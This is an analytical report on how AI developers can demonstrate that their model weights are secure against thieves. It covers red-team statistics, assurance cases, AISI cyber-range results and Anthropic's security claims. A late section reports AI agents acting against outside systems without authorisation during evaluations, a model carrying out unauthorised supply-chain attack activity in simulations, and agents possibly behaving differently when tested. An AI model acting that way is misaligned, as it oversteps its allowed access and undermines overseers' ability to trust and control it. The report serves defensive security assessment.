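One failed test attack proves very little about how often similar attacks would succeed. Suppose a developer stops a red team that has the resources of an OC3 group, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders. Even if such teams succeeded 95% of the time, one attack in 20 would fail, and the developer may have seen one of those failures.

Additional failed attacks strengthen the evidence, but only if the testers are about as capable as the attacker they stand in for. Matching a criminal's capability is easier than matching a state's, because testers can't legally use some of the methods that states use.

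### How many failed attacks are enough?

A test is clean if the testers fail to take the weights. If each attack independently has a chance p of success, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance is 5%. If p were any higher, n clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

If all five test attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. So a developer that has stopped five teams out of five can't rule out, at that confidence level, that more than four in ten such attacks would succeed.

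The table also shows how much work the tests would take if each used ten people for 16 weeks, as in the OC3 test outlined in the previous section.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate | Testers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 person-years |
| 5 | 45% | 15 person-years |
| 10 | 26% | 31 person-years |
| 20 | 14% | 62 person-years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 182 person-years |
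| 299 | Just under 1% | 920 person-years |

At nearly $2 million per test, 59 tests would cost about $116 million.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a death or complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula 3/n for the upper bound when n is more than 30. For 59 clean tests it gives 5.1%, which is close, but for five it gives 60%, which is much too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2022) suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 45% for five tests and just under 5% for 59.

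#### Assumptions behind the bound

The tests have to be comparable to the attack in question. If the testers are less capable than the real attacker, the bound doesn't apply to that attacker. Suppose a system has a flaw that only someone with a certain zero-day can exploit. If teams without that zero-day made a thousand test attacks and all of them failed, the bound would be 0.3%, but an attacker who had it could still succeed every time.

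The tests also have to be independent. Suppose half of all qualified teams know a technique that beats the developer's defences. If the developer hires five teams at random, the chance that none of them knows it is about 3%. If it hires one team five times, and the team learns nothing new in between, the chance that all five attacks fail is 50%. Using different companies helps, although their staff may have learned the same methods.

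#### What the bound doesn't mean

A 95% upper bound of 45% doesn't mean the true success rate has a 95% chance of being below 45%. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs both the test results and a prior, which is a judgement made before the tests about how likely each success rate is.

The choice of prior matters a good deal when there are few tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. For example, an assessor who has seen five test attacks fail might want to know the chance that at least one of the next 20 will succeed. A prior that treats every success rate as equally likely gives 77%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and yields 54%.

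According to the same article, using the upper bound to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. If the assessor treats 45% as the true rate, the calculated chance that at least one of the 20 attacks succeeds is above 99.99%. Because it is "better to be candid than conservative", the article recommends using all available information to choose the prior.

### Many operations against the same developer

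A low success rate per operation can add up to a high risk over many operations. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 1% per operation, the chance is still 18%.

This matters most for OC4, the class for standard state operations, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Those nations have many other targets, so no developer would face all of the operations. But a developer with one of the world's most capable models could plausibly face 20 over several years, from several countries.

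To keep the total risk from 20 operations below 5%, the developer must keep each operation's chance of success below about 0.26%. Showing this through testing alone would take 1,169 test attacks, all of which fail. Anyone who claims that a system would probably keep out OC4 attackers for years therefore has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the system's design.

Real operations may not be independent, and the risk could exceed 64% if the attackers learn more from each attempt than the developer does.

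### What can't testers do?

Testers have to obey the law and act ethically, and the developer can permit them to attack only what it controls. A red team can't threaten an employee's family, for example, but RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their relatives.

Budgets and deadlines also limit what testers can do. A full-scale imitation of an operation in OC5, the most heavily funded class, could take 1,000 people years and cost $1 billion. If that single test failed, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks would still be 95%.

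Commercial testers also don't usually have a stock of zero-days. A security company that finds a serious flaw in a popular product normally reports it so the vendor can fix it, whereas a state can keep the flaw secret and use it against many targets.

The table compares five methods of attack. RAND scores each method's chance of success against a company with ordinary security from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%).

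| Method | Score for OC3, OC4, OC5 | What an OC3 test can include | What testers can't reproduce at OC4 and OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 5, 5, 5 | Deceptive emails, phone calls and visits | A relationship that an intelligence officer builds over years |
| Individual zero-days | 4, 5, 5 | Several weeks of searching for new flaws | A stock of flaws collected over years |
| Bribery | 4, 4, 5 | A staged offer, to see whether the employee reports it | A real offer from a government |
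| Extortion | 4, 4, 5 | Almost nothing beyond training exercises | Real threats against employees or their relatives |
| Placing a spy as a job candidate | 1, 3, 5 | A false application, to check the screening | A spy who earns colleagues' trust over several years |

Testers can also try known software flaws, stolen passwords, misuse of an employee's access and secret entry to a building. These attacks cover much of what an OC3 group would do. Bribery and extortion are the main gaps at OC3, since both already score 4 there.

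A developer can partly fill those gaps by giving a tester a real employee's account and permissions. This shows how much a bribed or threatened employee could take, but not how likely employees are to give in.

Testers imitating OC4 and OC5 attackers also can't intercept communications with a government's help or secretly alter a supplier's product. They can't pose as an investor who presses the company to relax its security, although RAND recommends vetting investors at SL4 because of this risk. Some states may also have attack methods that nobody else knows about, so testers couldn't include them.

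Sometimes a test exaggerates the danger. According to a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, people noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information. A professional tester who plays a disgruntled employee has no real grievance or money troubles for colleagues to notice, so they might succeed where a real insider would have been caught.

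### Substitutes for the missing attacks

For some attacks that testers can't carry out, developers can use easier tests, mathematical proof or structured argument instead. Each covers only part of the problem.

#### Assumed-breach tests

An assumed-breach test gives the attackers inside access from the start, for example through an employee's laptop, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how often a state could plant a spy or compromise a supplier. It can assume the state always succeeds and measure what the attackers can do from there.

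The chance of theft by a given route is the chance of getting a foothold multiplied by the chance of reaching the weights from it. If 20 comparable, independent assumed-breach tests all fail to reach the weights, the upper bound on the chance of reaching them from the foothold is 14%. The same upper bound applies to the whole route, even if every attacker gets the foothold.

These tests can be shorter because the team doesn't have to break in. A test with four people working for two weeks takes eight person-weeks, so a developer could run 20 of them with the 160 person-weeks of one full OC3 test. But an attacker with several months might find something that four people miss in two weeks, so short tests may not be comparable to the real attack.

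The result also applies only to the footholds tested. Twenty failed attacks from researchers' laptops don't show what an attacker could do from the backup system. Because the team skips the break-in, the result also doesn't account for the defenders' chance to notice a real one.

#### A hypothetical zero-day

A referee can give the testers control of a product as if they had a zero-day in it. For example, the testers might choose the software that staff use to connect from home, and the developer would give them an administrator's account on it. Assuming that attackers have a zero-day is realistic, since RAND reports that attackers exploited at least 186 of the software vulnerabilities discovered in 2022 and that many actors find flaws years before anyone reports them.

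This kind of test can show how many products an attacker would have to defeat. A system that loses its weights when the team is given one hypothetical zero-day is much weaker than one that holds until the team has three.

However, there may be too many combinations to test. If 30 products could affect the security of the weights, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. The test also can't show how likely an attacker is to have these zero-days. With enough of them, an attacker could defeat almost any system, so the developer still has to judge how many to allow for.

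#### Testing layers one at a time

Testing each independent security layer separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole system. Suppose a developer claims that an attack would defeat all four of its layers only once in 10,000 times. To support this by testing the whole system, the developer would need about 30,000 tests in which the attack fails every time. For a single layer, 29 such tests are enough to bring the upper bound on the attack's chance of success below 10%, so testing all four layers would take 116.

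The developer could then multiply the four figures to get one in 10,000, but only if the layers have no shared cause of failure, which the 116 tests don't establish.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets a precise specification for every possible input. RAND recommends it at SL5 for hardware that is critical to the security of the weights.

Ordinary testing can't try every input, even for a simple component. Suppose a device adds two 32-bit numbers, the amount of data already sent and the amount waiting to be sent, and compares the total with a limit. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but a proof can cover every pair.

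Proofs are much harder for large, complicated systems. SL4 requires every connection to the protected area to pass through very simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code. One advantage of this requirement is that engineers have a better chance of verifying the components between an attacker and the weights if those components are few and small.

A proof shows only that a design meets its specification. If the specification covers which data may leave a device but not timing, the device could meet it and still reveal secrets through how long it takes to respond. The manufactured chip might also differ from the design, or an administrator might connect a cable that bypasses the device.

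#### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is secure enough for a stated purpose. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and states the remaining doubts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers make such an argument, which it calls a safety case, for models they use internally. The guide covers harmful actions by AI models and by insiders, but the method also suits outside attacks.

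In their account, a safety case should make the developer's reasoning open to challenge, present the strongest counterarguments and explain why any expected evidence is missing, but it doesn't have to be a formal proof. They think arguments based on access controls and monitoring are strongest when the developer regularly tests those measures with simulated attacks.

Part of an invented case for OC3 might look like this:

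| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy of the weights is | Searches that found every dummy file planted by an assessor | The searches didn't cover employees' home computers |
| An attacker with a researcher's account can't take the weights | 20 clean assumed-breach tests | All 20 used accounts from the same department |
| Staff would stop an intruder in time | They caught the last two red teams within a day | Both teams used similar tools |
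| A bribed employee can't act alone | A year of records showing two genuine approvals for each sensitive action | Nobody has tested whether the approvers would notice a well-disguised request |

Listing the doubts about a test result shows an assessor where more testing would help most. It also makes it harder for a developer to present a test of one attack route as evidence about all of them.

Still, the developer usually writes the case and wants readers to accept it. A list of doubts can't include an attack route that nobody has thought of. The case as a whole can also be weak even when each claim in it is fairly strong. If the developer is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 66% sure that all four are true.

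Outsiders may have trouble checking the evidence. Delaney and colleagues note that companies rarely publish penetration test reports, because the details could help an attacker. They recommend giving regulators the sensitive material on insiders in a confidential annex.

### Combining an audit with a red-team test

An assessor who has results from both an audit and a red-team test can combine them with Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability according to how likely the evidence is under each possibility. The numbers in this example are invented.

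Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers would resist an OC3 attack, meaning that each of the 300 has a 90% chance of stopping such an attack. Before seeing any evidence about a particular developer, the assessor should put the chance that it is one of the 300 at 30%.

Of the developers that would resist, 90% pass the audit and 90% get a clean result on the red-team test. Of the others, 50% pass the audit and 30% get a clean red-team result. We assume for now that the two results are independent within each group.

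| Developers | Would resist | Wouldn't resist | Chance that one of them would resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Passed the audit | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| Passed the audit and had a clean test | 243 | 105 | 70% |

Passing the audit raises the estimated chance that a developer would resist an attack from 30% to 44%, and passing the red-team test then raises it to 70%. The test has the larger effect because vulnerable developers are less likely to pass it than to pass the audit. If the red team had succeeded, the estimate would have fallen from 44% to about 10%, because only 27 of the 272 developers that passed the audit but failed the test would resist.

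One clean test can support an estimate of 70%, even though its upper bound on the success rate is 95%, because the estimate, unlike the bound, assumes that red teams beat 70% of vulnerable developers. To justify that assumption, an assessor would need to know how often comparable teams beat systems that had serious weaknesses.

#### When the audit and the test overlap

A failed test attack adds less evidence to a passed audit if the auditor and the red team look for the same weaknesses. A vulnerable developer that fixed its old software and weak passwords to pass the audit has also removed the red team's easiest ways in. Its remaining flaws may be ones that neither would find.

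Suppose the test is still clean for 30% of all vulnerable developers, or 210 of the 700, but all 210 are among the 350 that passed the audit. The test is then clean for 60% of the vulnerable developers that passed the audit. The chance that a developer with a passed audit and a clean test would resist is 243 out of 453, or 54%. An assessor who wrongly treated the two results as independent would still calculate 70%.

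In the worst case, 90% of the vulnerable developers that passed the audit would also get a clean test, the same share as among those that would resist. The estimate would then stay at 44%, because a clean test would add no information. The developer can reduce the overlap between the test and the audit by asking the red team to focus on what the audit left out, such as combinations of weaknesses or systems outside its scope.

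#### When the attacker is stronger than the testers

The same clean test is much weaker evidence about OC4. Suppose that after an audit the assessor again estimates a 44% chance, this time that the developer would resist a state operation. A red team with only OC3 means might fail against 90% of the developers that would resist the state and 80% of those that wouldn't. Its failure would raise the estimate only from 44% to 46%.

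### "No theft is known"

If nobody is known to have stolen a developer's weights, that is some evidence that its security works. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anyone has seriously tried to steal them and whether the developer would have noticed.

RAND states that most advanced persistent threats, its term for capable attackers such as state groups, remain in place for years before anyone discovers them. Weight theft is also easy to miss because the originals stay where they were.

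Capable attackers also appear to be active. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a 150% rise in China-related activity in 2024. It adds that Chinese operations have breached US telecommunications companies, among other targets, and that breaches at leading AI developers have worried lawmakers. These cases make it risky to assume that nobody has tried to steal model weights, though they don't show that anyone has secretly taken a particular model's weights.

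Another invented example shows that a clean record may be weak evidence. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 developers would resist, and that none of these loses its weights. Thieves take the weights of half of the other 700, and each victim has a 20% chance of noticing. Of the 350 victims, 70 will notice and 280 won't. That leaves 930 developers with no known theft, of which 300 (32%) would resist, so a clean record raises the estimate by only two percentage points.

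If victims noticed 90% of thefts, the same record would raise the estimate to 44%. A developer that wants credit for its record should therefore show how often and how quickly its staff have detected unannounced red teams.

The argument is somewhat stronger when applied to thieves who would sell or publish the weights, because a stolen model might then turn up online. A state that wanted the model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

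## Does a demonstrated level stay valid as systems and attackers change?

A demonstrated level stays valid only while the system and attackers remain much as they were during the test. Either can change within months. A developer might add a computing cluster that holds another copy of the weights, or attackers might get better tools.

This limits how much evidence a developer can build up. Running the 59 clean OC3 tests from the previous section one after another, at 16 weeks each, would take about 18 years. The first results would be out of date long before the last test began.

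### Changes to the system

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a system's settings from the ones somebody approved or tested. For example, an engineer opens a network connection to fix an urgent fault and forgets to close it. Larger changes can also make a test result obsolete:

- A new cluster may receive a copy of the weights before the security team has set up its limit on outgoing data.
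- New staff bring new accounts that an attacker can steal.
- A new vendor may need remote access, as Target's refrigeration contractor did.
- A researcher may get a temporary exemption that nobody cancels.
- A copy of the weights may stay on a server after an experiment ends.

RAND's 38 attack vectors include incorrect configuration and extra, less secure copies of data. Its SL2 benchmark includes monitoring for both. SL3 adds frequent comparisons of each system with a "gold image", a saved record of how the system should be set up.

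These comparisons catch changes that nobody approved. They don't help if a manager approves a dangerous change and the team updates the gold image to match. The team also can't run them on a new cluster until it has defined a gold image for that cluster.

Suppose a developer makes 20 changes a week that could affect security, and each has a 0.1% chance of opening a route to the weights. After 26 weeks, the chance that at least one change has opened a route is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41%. If automatic checks find and close 90% of these routes within a week, the chance that any route more than a week old is still open falls to about 5%. A developer with good checks can therefore rely on a test result for much longer than a developer without them.

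### Changes to the attacker

The feasibility scores behind RAND's lists describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks "might change substantially over time", partly because new tools make existing attacks available to more people. Some of the best public evidence of such a change comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

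#### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

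In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

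The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the most capable models precisely.

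With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year and by about 70% over a 16-week red-team test. A team that chose its AI tools on the first day of the test could have outdated ones by the last. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a forecast.

#### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder target, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on individual computers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

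The goal was to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator password for the research section, which would give control of that section's Windows systems. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
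|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. This bound applies only to this network under these conditions, so it can't be used to estimate the share of other networks the model could break into.

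The result shows how a security claim can become false without any change to the system. If the owner of this network had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, they would have seen no successful attacks, but every attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

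Part of the result came from a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, although they still had no login details. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the error. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. A real developer could make the same kind of mistake when adding a cluster, and its reviewers could miss it too.

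Zero Energy still lacked much of what RAND asks for at SL3. No staff watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models had to obtain only one short piece of data, whereas someone stealing model weights may have to move a terabyte past a limit on outgoing traffic.

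### Does an OC2 budget now buy OC3 abilities?

At $168 a run, the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation would pay for 59 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's, and the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation would pay for five. That price doesn't include the cost of getting into a real network or avoiding its defenders.

An attacker using the public versions of these models would also have to get past their cyber safeguards, which were disabled in AISI's tests, and OpenAI can monitor how customers use the models. Attackers don't face these obstacles with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the leading models since 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. The NCSC's Peter Haigh now puts the lag at four to six months and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. AISI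 had cautioned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match the leading models' latest jumps in ability.

AI helps much less with attacks that depend on people, places or official powers. The table compares RAND's 2024 scores with what AI might change. The last column is a judgement, since RAND has not published new scores for weights.

| Ability | 2024 score for OC2 and OC3 | What AI might change for an OC2 attacker |
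|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 4 and 5 | More messages, better tailored to each person |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 2 and 4 | Much of the gap could close, because a model can do work that needed several specialists |
| Bribery | 1 and 4 | Little, because the attacker still needs money and a willing employee |
| Extortion | 1 and 4 | Some help with finding compromising information, but the threat has to be credible |

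Abilities that RAND attributes mainly to states should remain even scarcer. A model can write a convincing job application, but a spy still has to work at the company for years. A model also can't give a criminal group legal power over a telecommunications company.

Some supply-chain attacks require physical access, such as altering a chip at the factory or during shipment. Others, such as inserting malicious code into software that the developer uses, may require only computer access, and AI could help with those. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

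#### What happens to the classes

Because RAND's attacker classes are comparative, one person with good enough AI tools could count as OC3. This keeps the definition of SL3 usable but means many more people could mount an OC3 operation. Ten professionals with the same tools could also do more than ten professionals could in 2024. If a red team used 2024 tools and failed to take the weights, that is little evidence that the system would withstand either the one person or the ten professionals with the newer tools.

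The number of attacks matters as well as their quality. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds attack scenarios around RAND's attacker classes, measures the increase due to AI as "volume uplift". This is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The largest estimated increases were for phishing by OC1 attackers and data breaches by OC2 attackers.

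For example, suppose AI raised the number of serious operations against a developer from four to 20, and each had a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft would rise from 19% to 64%, even though the developer's security against a single operation had not changed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* also discusses whether AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger, better-defended ones. This matters more for AI developers, but it is harder to estimate, and the paper has no simple equation for it.

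### How far do the simulations carry over?

Haigh wrote that the Zero Energy results aren't proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. An AI developer with SL3 monitoring might notice an attack that went unopposed in the simulation.

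Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating its claims about Mythos, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reasonable criticism of any claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't reassure defenders, because it means that two companies have such a model instead of one.

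However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser might have helped the models. Haigh also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK networks without help. According to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, though the attacks alone don't show how much the AI contributed.

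There is good evidence that AI has made it easier for attackers to move through a network where nobody responds to the intrusion, but much less evidence about networks where somebody does. An assessor should now give a developer little credit for an internal network that is merely complicated, and more for staff who respond quickly and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

### How much does AI help defenders?

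Developers can use the same models to find their own weaknesses. AISI tried several leading models on a test copy of its own systems, with the same defences and detection as the real ones, and every model found something worth fixing. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, because they can give the model their source code and settings and can search a new cluster for weaknesses before any weights arrive.

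Suppose a system has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker steal the weights. Without AI, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now suppose AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 50%, but also gives the developer a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw first. The attacker's chance per flaw is again 5%, and the overall risk is still about 40%. If the developer has only a 50% chance of fixing each flaw first, the overall risk rises to about 94%.

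So who benefits more depends largely on how quickly the developer fixes the flaws it finds. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By that standard, a developer shouldn't rely on RAND's 2024 scores without checking which ones AI has made outdated.

AI can also add flaws to software. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code may spread vulnerable software at scale. The experts they consulted ranked research into more secure code generation fifth in importance.

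### Is an AI agent an insider?

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents, including one in 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) acted against real outside systems without authorisation during evaluations.

Like the insiders in RAND's classification, an AI agent that a developer uses for its own research has legitimate access to internal systems. It may also run on the servers that hold its weights. SL2 doesn't address insiders, so it may not stop such an agent.

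In other respects, the agent fits OC3 poorly. A capable agent could combine an insider's access with much of the skill of ten outside professionals, and a developer may run hundreds of copies at once. The feasibility scores don't cover this combination, although RAND's advice to assume unexpected access at SL3 partly compensates.

Some controls on employees also work differently for agents:

- Background checks and signs of money troubles reveal nothing about an agent. Tests of its behaviour are the nearest equivalent, but it may behave differently in real work.
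- Approval by two people still works if both are human. If two copies of the same model approve each other's requests, one flaw in the model could defeat both.
- A developer can record everything an agent does and stop it immediately, which it can't do with an employee.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems attacking the servers that host them fifth for cost-effectiveness, and rules for what agents may do third for importance. Until such work produces a better classification, a developer could treat an agent as a separate attacker. The developer could give the agent its usual permissions, instruct it to take a dummy set of weights, and see how far it gets. This would test the agent's ability to take weights, but not how likely it is to try without being told to.

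### What would a dated claim contain?

A claim that a developer has demonstrated SL3 should include the date of the demonstration and the system tested. It should also name the AI tools the testers had, because a network that withstands attacks using one model can be breached using another released four months later. The entries in this table are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test date | January 4 to April 23, 2027 |
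| System version | Two named clusters, the customer service and all 14 known storage locations, with their settings on January 4 and a list of later changes |
| Attacker | Ten testers with $360,000, design documents and, after four weeks, an employee's account |
| Attacker's AI tools | The strongest model available to the testers, with cyber safeguards disabled, updated during the test |
| Result | No theft, and both independent layers held |
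| Left untested | Bribery, extortion and suppliers' own computers |
| Expiry | October 23, 2027, or earlier if an event below requires a new test |

AISI's account of Zero Energy contains several of these details. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI, and disclosed the missing defences, the router error and the age of the software patches, so readers can judge which networks the result might apply to.

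The claim should also list events that trigger a retest, so that the developer can't decide afterwards that a change was unimportant. A sensible list might include:

- weights on a new cluster or in a storage location that the test didn't cover;
- a change to the login system or to either independent layer;
- a new vendor or group of staff with access to the weights;
- an exemption that lets anyone bypass the copy-resistant interface;
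- a new AI model that succeeds at attacks the testers' model couldn't complete;
- a break-in, or the discovery of an unrecorded copy of the weights.

These events don't all require another 16-week test. After adding a cluster, the developer could run a short assumed-breach test from it. After a much better model is released, the developer could give it the red team's starting access and have it repeat the parts of the attack that take place on computers. If these runs were as cheap as those on Zero Energy, it would be practical to do them every week, though they wouldn't show whether employees take bribes or guards check passes.

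The expiry date limits the risk from changes that nobody notices. In the earlier example of 20 changes a week, the chance of an open route reaches 10% after about five weeks without automatic checks, or after about a year with checks that close 90% of new routes. The date may need to be earlier because attackers also improve. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a one-year claim would, by its end, have to cover attackers whose AI can handle tasks nearly six times as long as the testers' AI could.

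When a claim expires, an assessor should treat the old result as weaker evidence, though the developer may still be secure. The assessor should ask what has changed since the test and whether the developer has checked those changes. If the developer can't list the changes, the assessor can't tell how much of the tested system is still in place.

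## What do frontier developers claim, and what has been checked?

Anthropic claims that its model weights are well protected against criminals and most other thieves without state backing. It makes no such claim about states that target it or about employees with access to the weights. Auditors have certified its general security programme, and outside reviewers have read some of its unpublished risk analysis. But its main public report on these protections mentions simulated attacks without giving their results, so outsiders can't tell how often the protections would stop an attack.

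Anthropic's published commitments are more detailed than most. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments and don't show whether the companies follow them.

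### Claims about controls, levels and attackers

A security claim can mean that a developer has certain controls, aims for one of RAND's levels, or can stop a certain attacker. The claims in the table come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and the July version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Others come from its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

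| Claim | Subject | Public evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 100 new controls" (2025) | Controls | Certificates for the general security programme, and a mention of unnamed auditors who reviewed an early design |
| A standard that requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" (2025) | Attackers | A mention of outside testers, without results |
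| Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some future models (2026) | RAND level | None needed, because this is a recommendation to the industry and not a claim about Anthropic |
| Ten named controls protect the weights (August 2026) | Controls | No outside review of the report when it came out |
| No frontier developer can stop both sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days (August 2026) | Attackers | None. This is Anthropic's own estimate |

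The last claim comes closest, in these documents, to estimating which levels developers have reached. It seems to imply that nobody has reached SL4, where the attackers include leading state agencies. It leaves open whether anyone has reached SL3, because a developer that could stop every insider but not every state would still not meet Anthropic's standard. Anthropic also can't inspect its competitors' defences, and it looks better if they share its weakness.

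### Which thieves does ASL-3 cover?

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

Anthropic's announcement describes the ASL-3 security controls as "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors", though the full standard is more specific. The RAND classes in this table are a rough match because Anthropic doesn't use them to define ASL-3.

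| Thief | Covered by ASL-3? | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists and corporate spies | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| Employees who have no access to systems that process the weights | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes | Usually below OC4 |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | OC4 or OC5 |
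| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days | No | Probably OC4 |

The third row is the main reason not to read ASL-3 as SL3. OC3 includes insiders who already have significant access. Anthropic calls these insiders "sophisticated" based on their access, not their skill. A researcher with no hacking skills counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour on a server that processes the weights.

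Anthropic widened this exclusion in the month it activated ASL-3. Until May 14, 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it changed one footnote, but the insiders it newly excluded have the most direct access to the weights.

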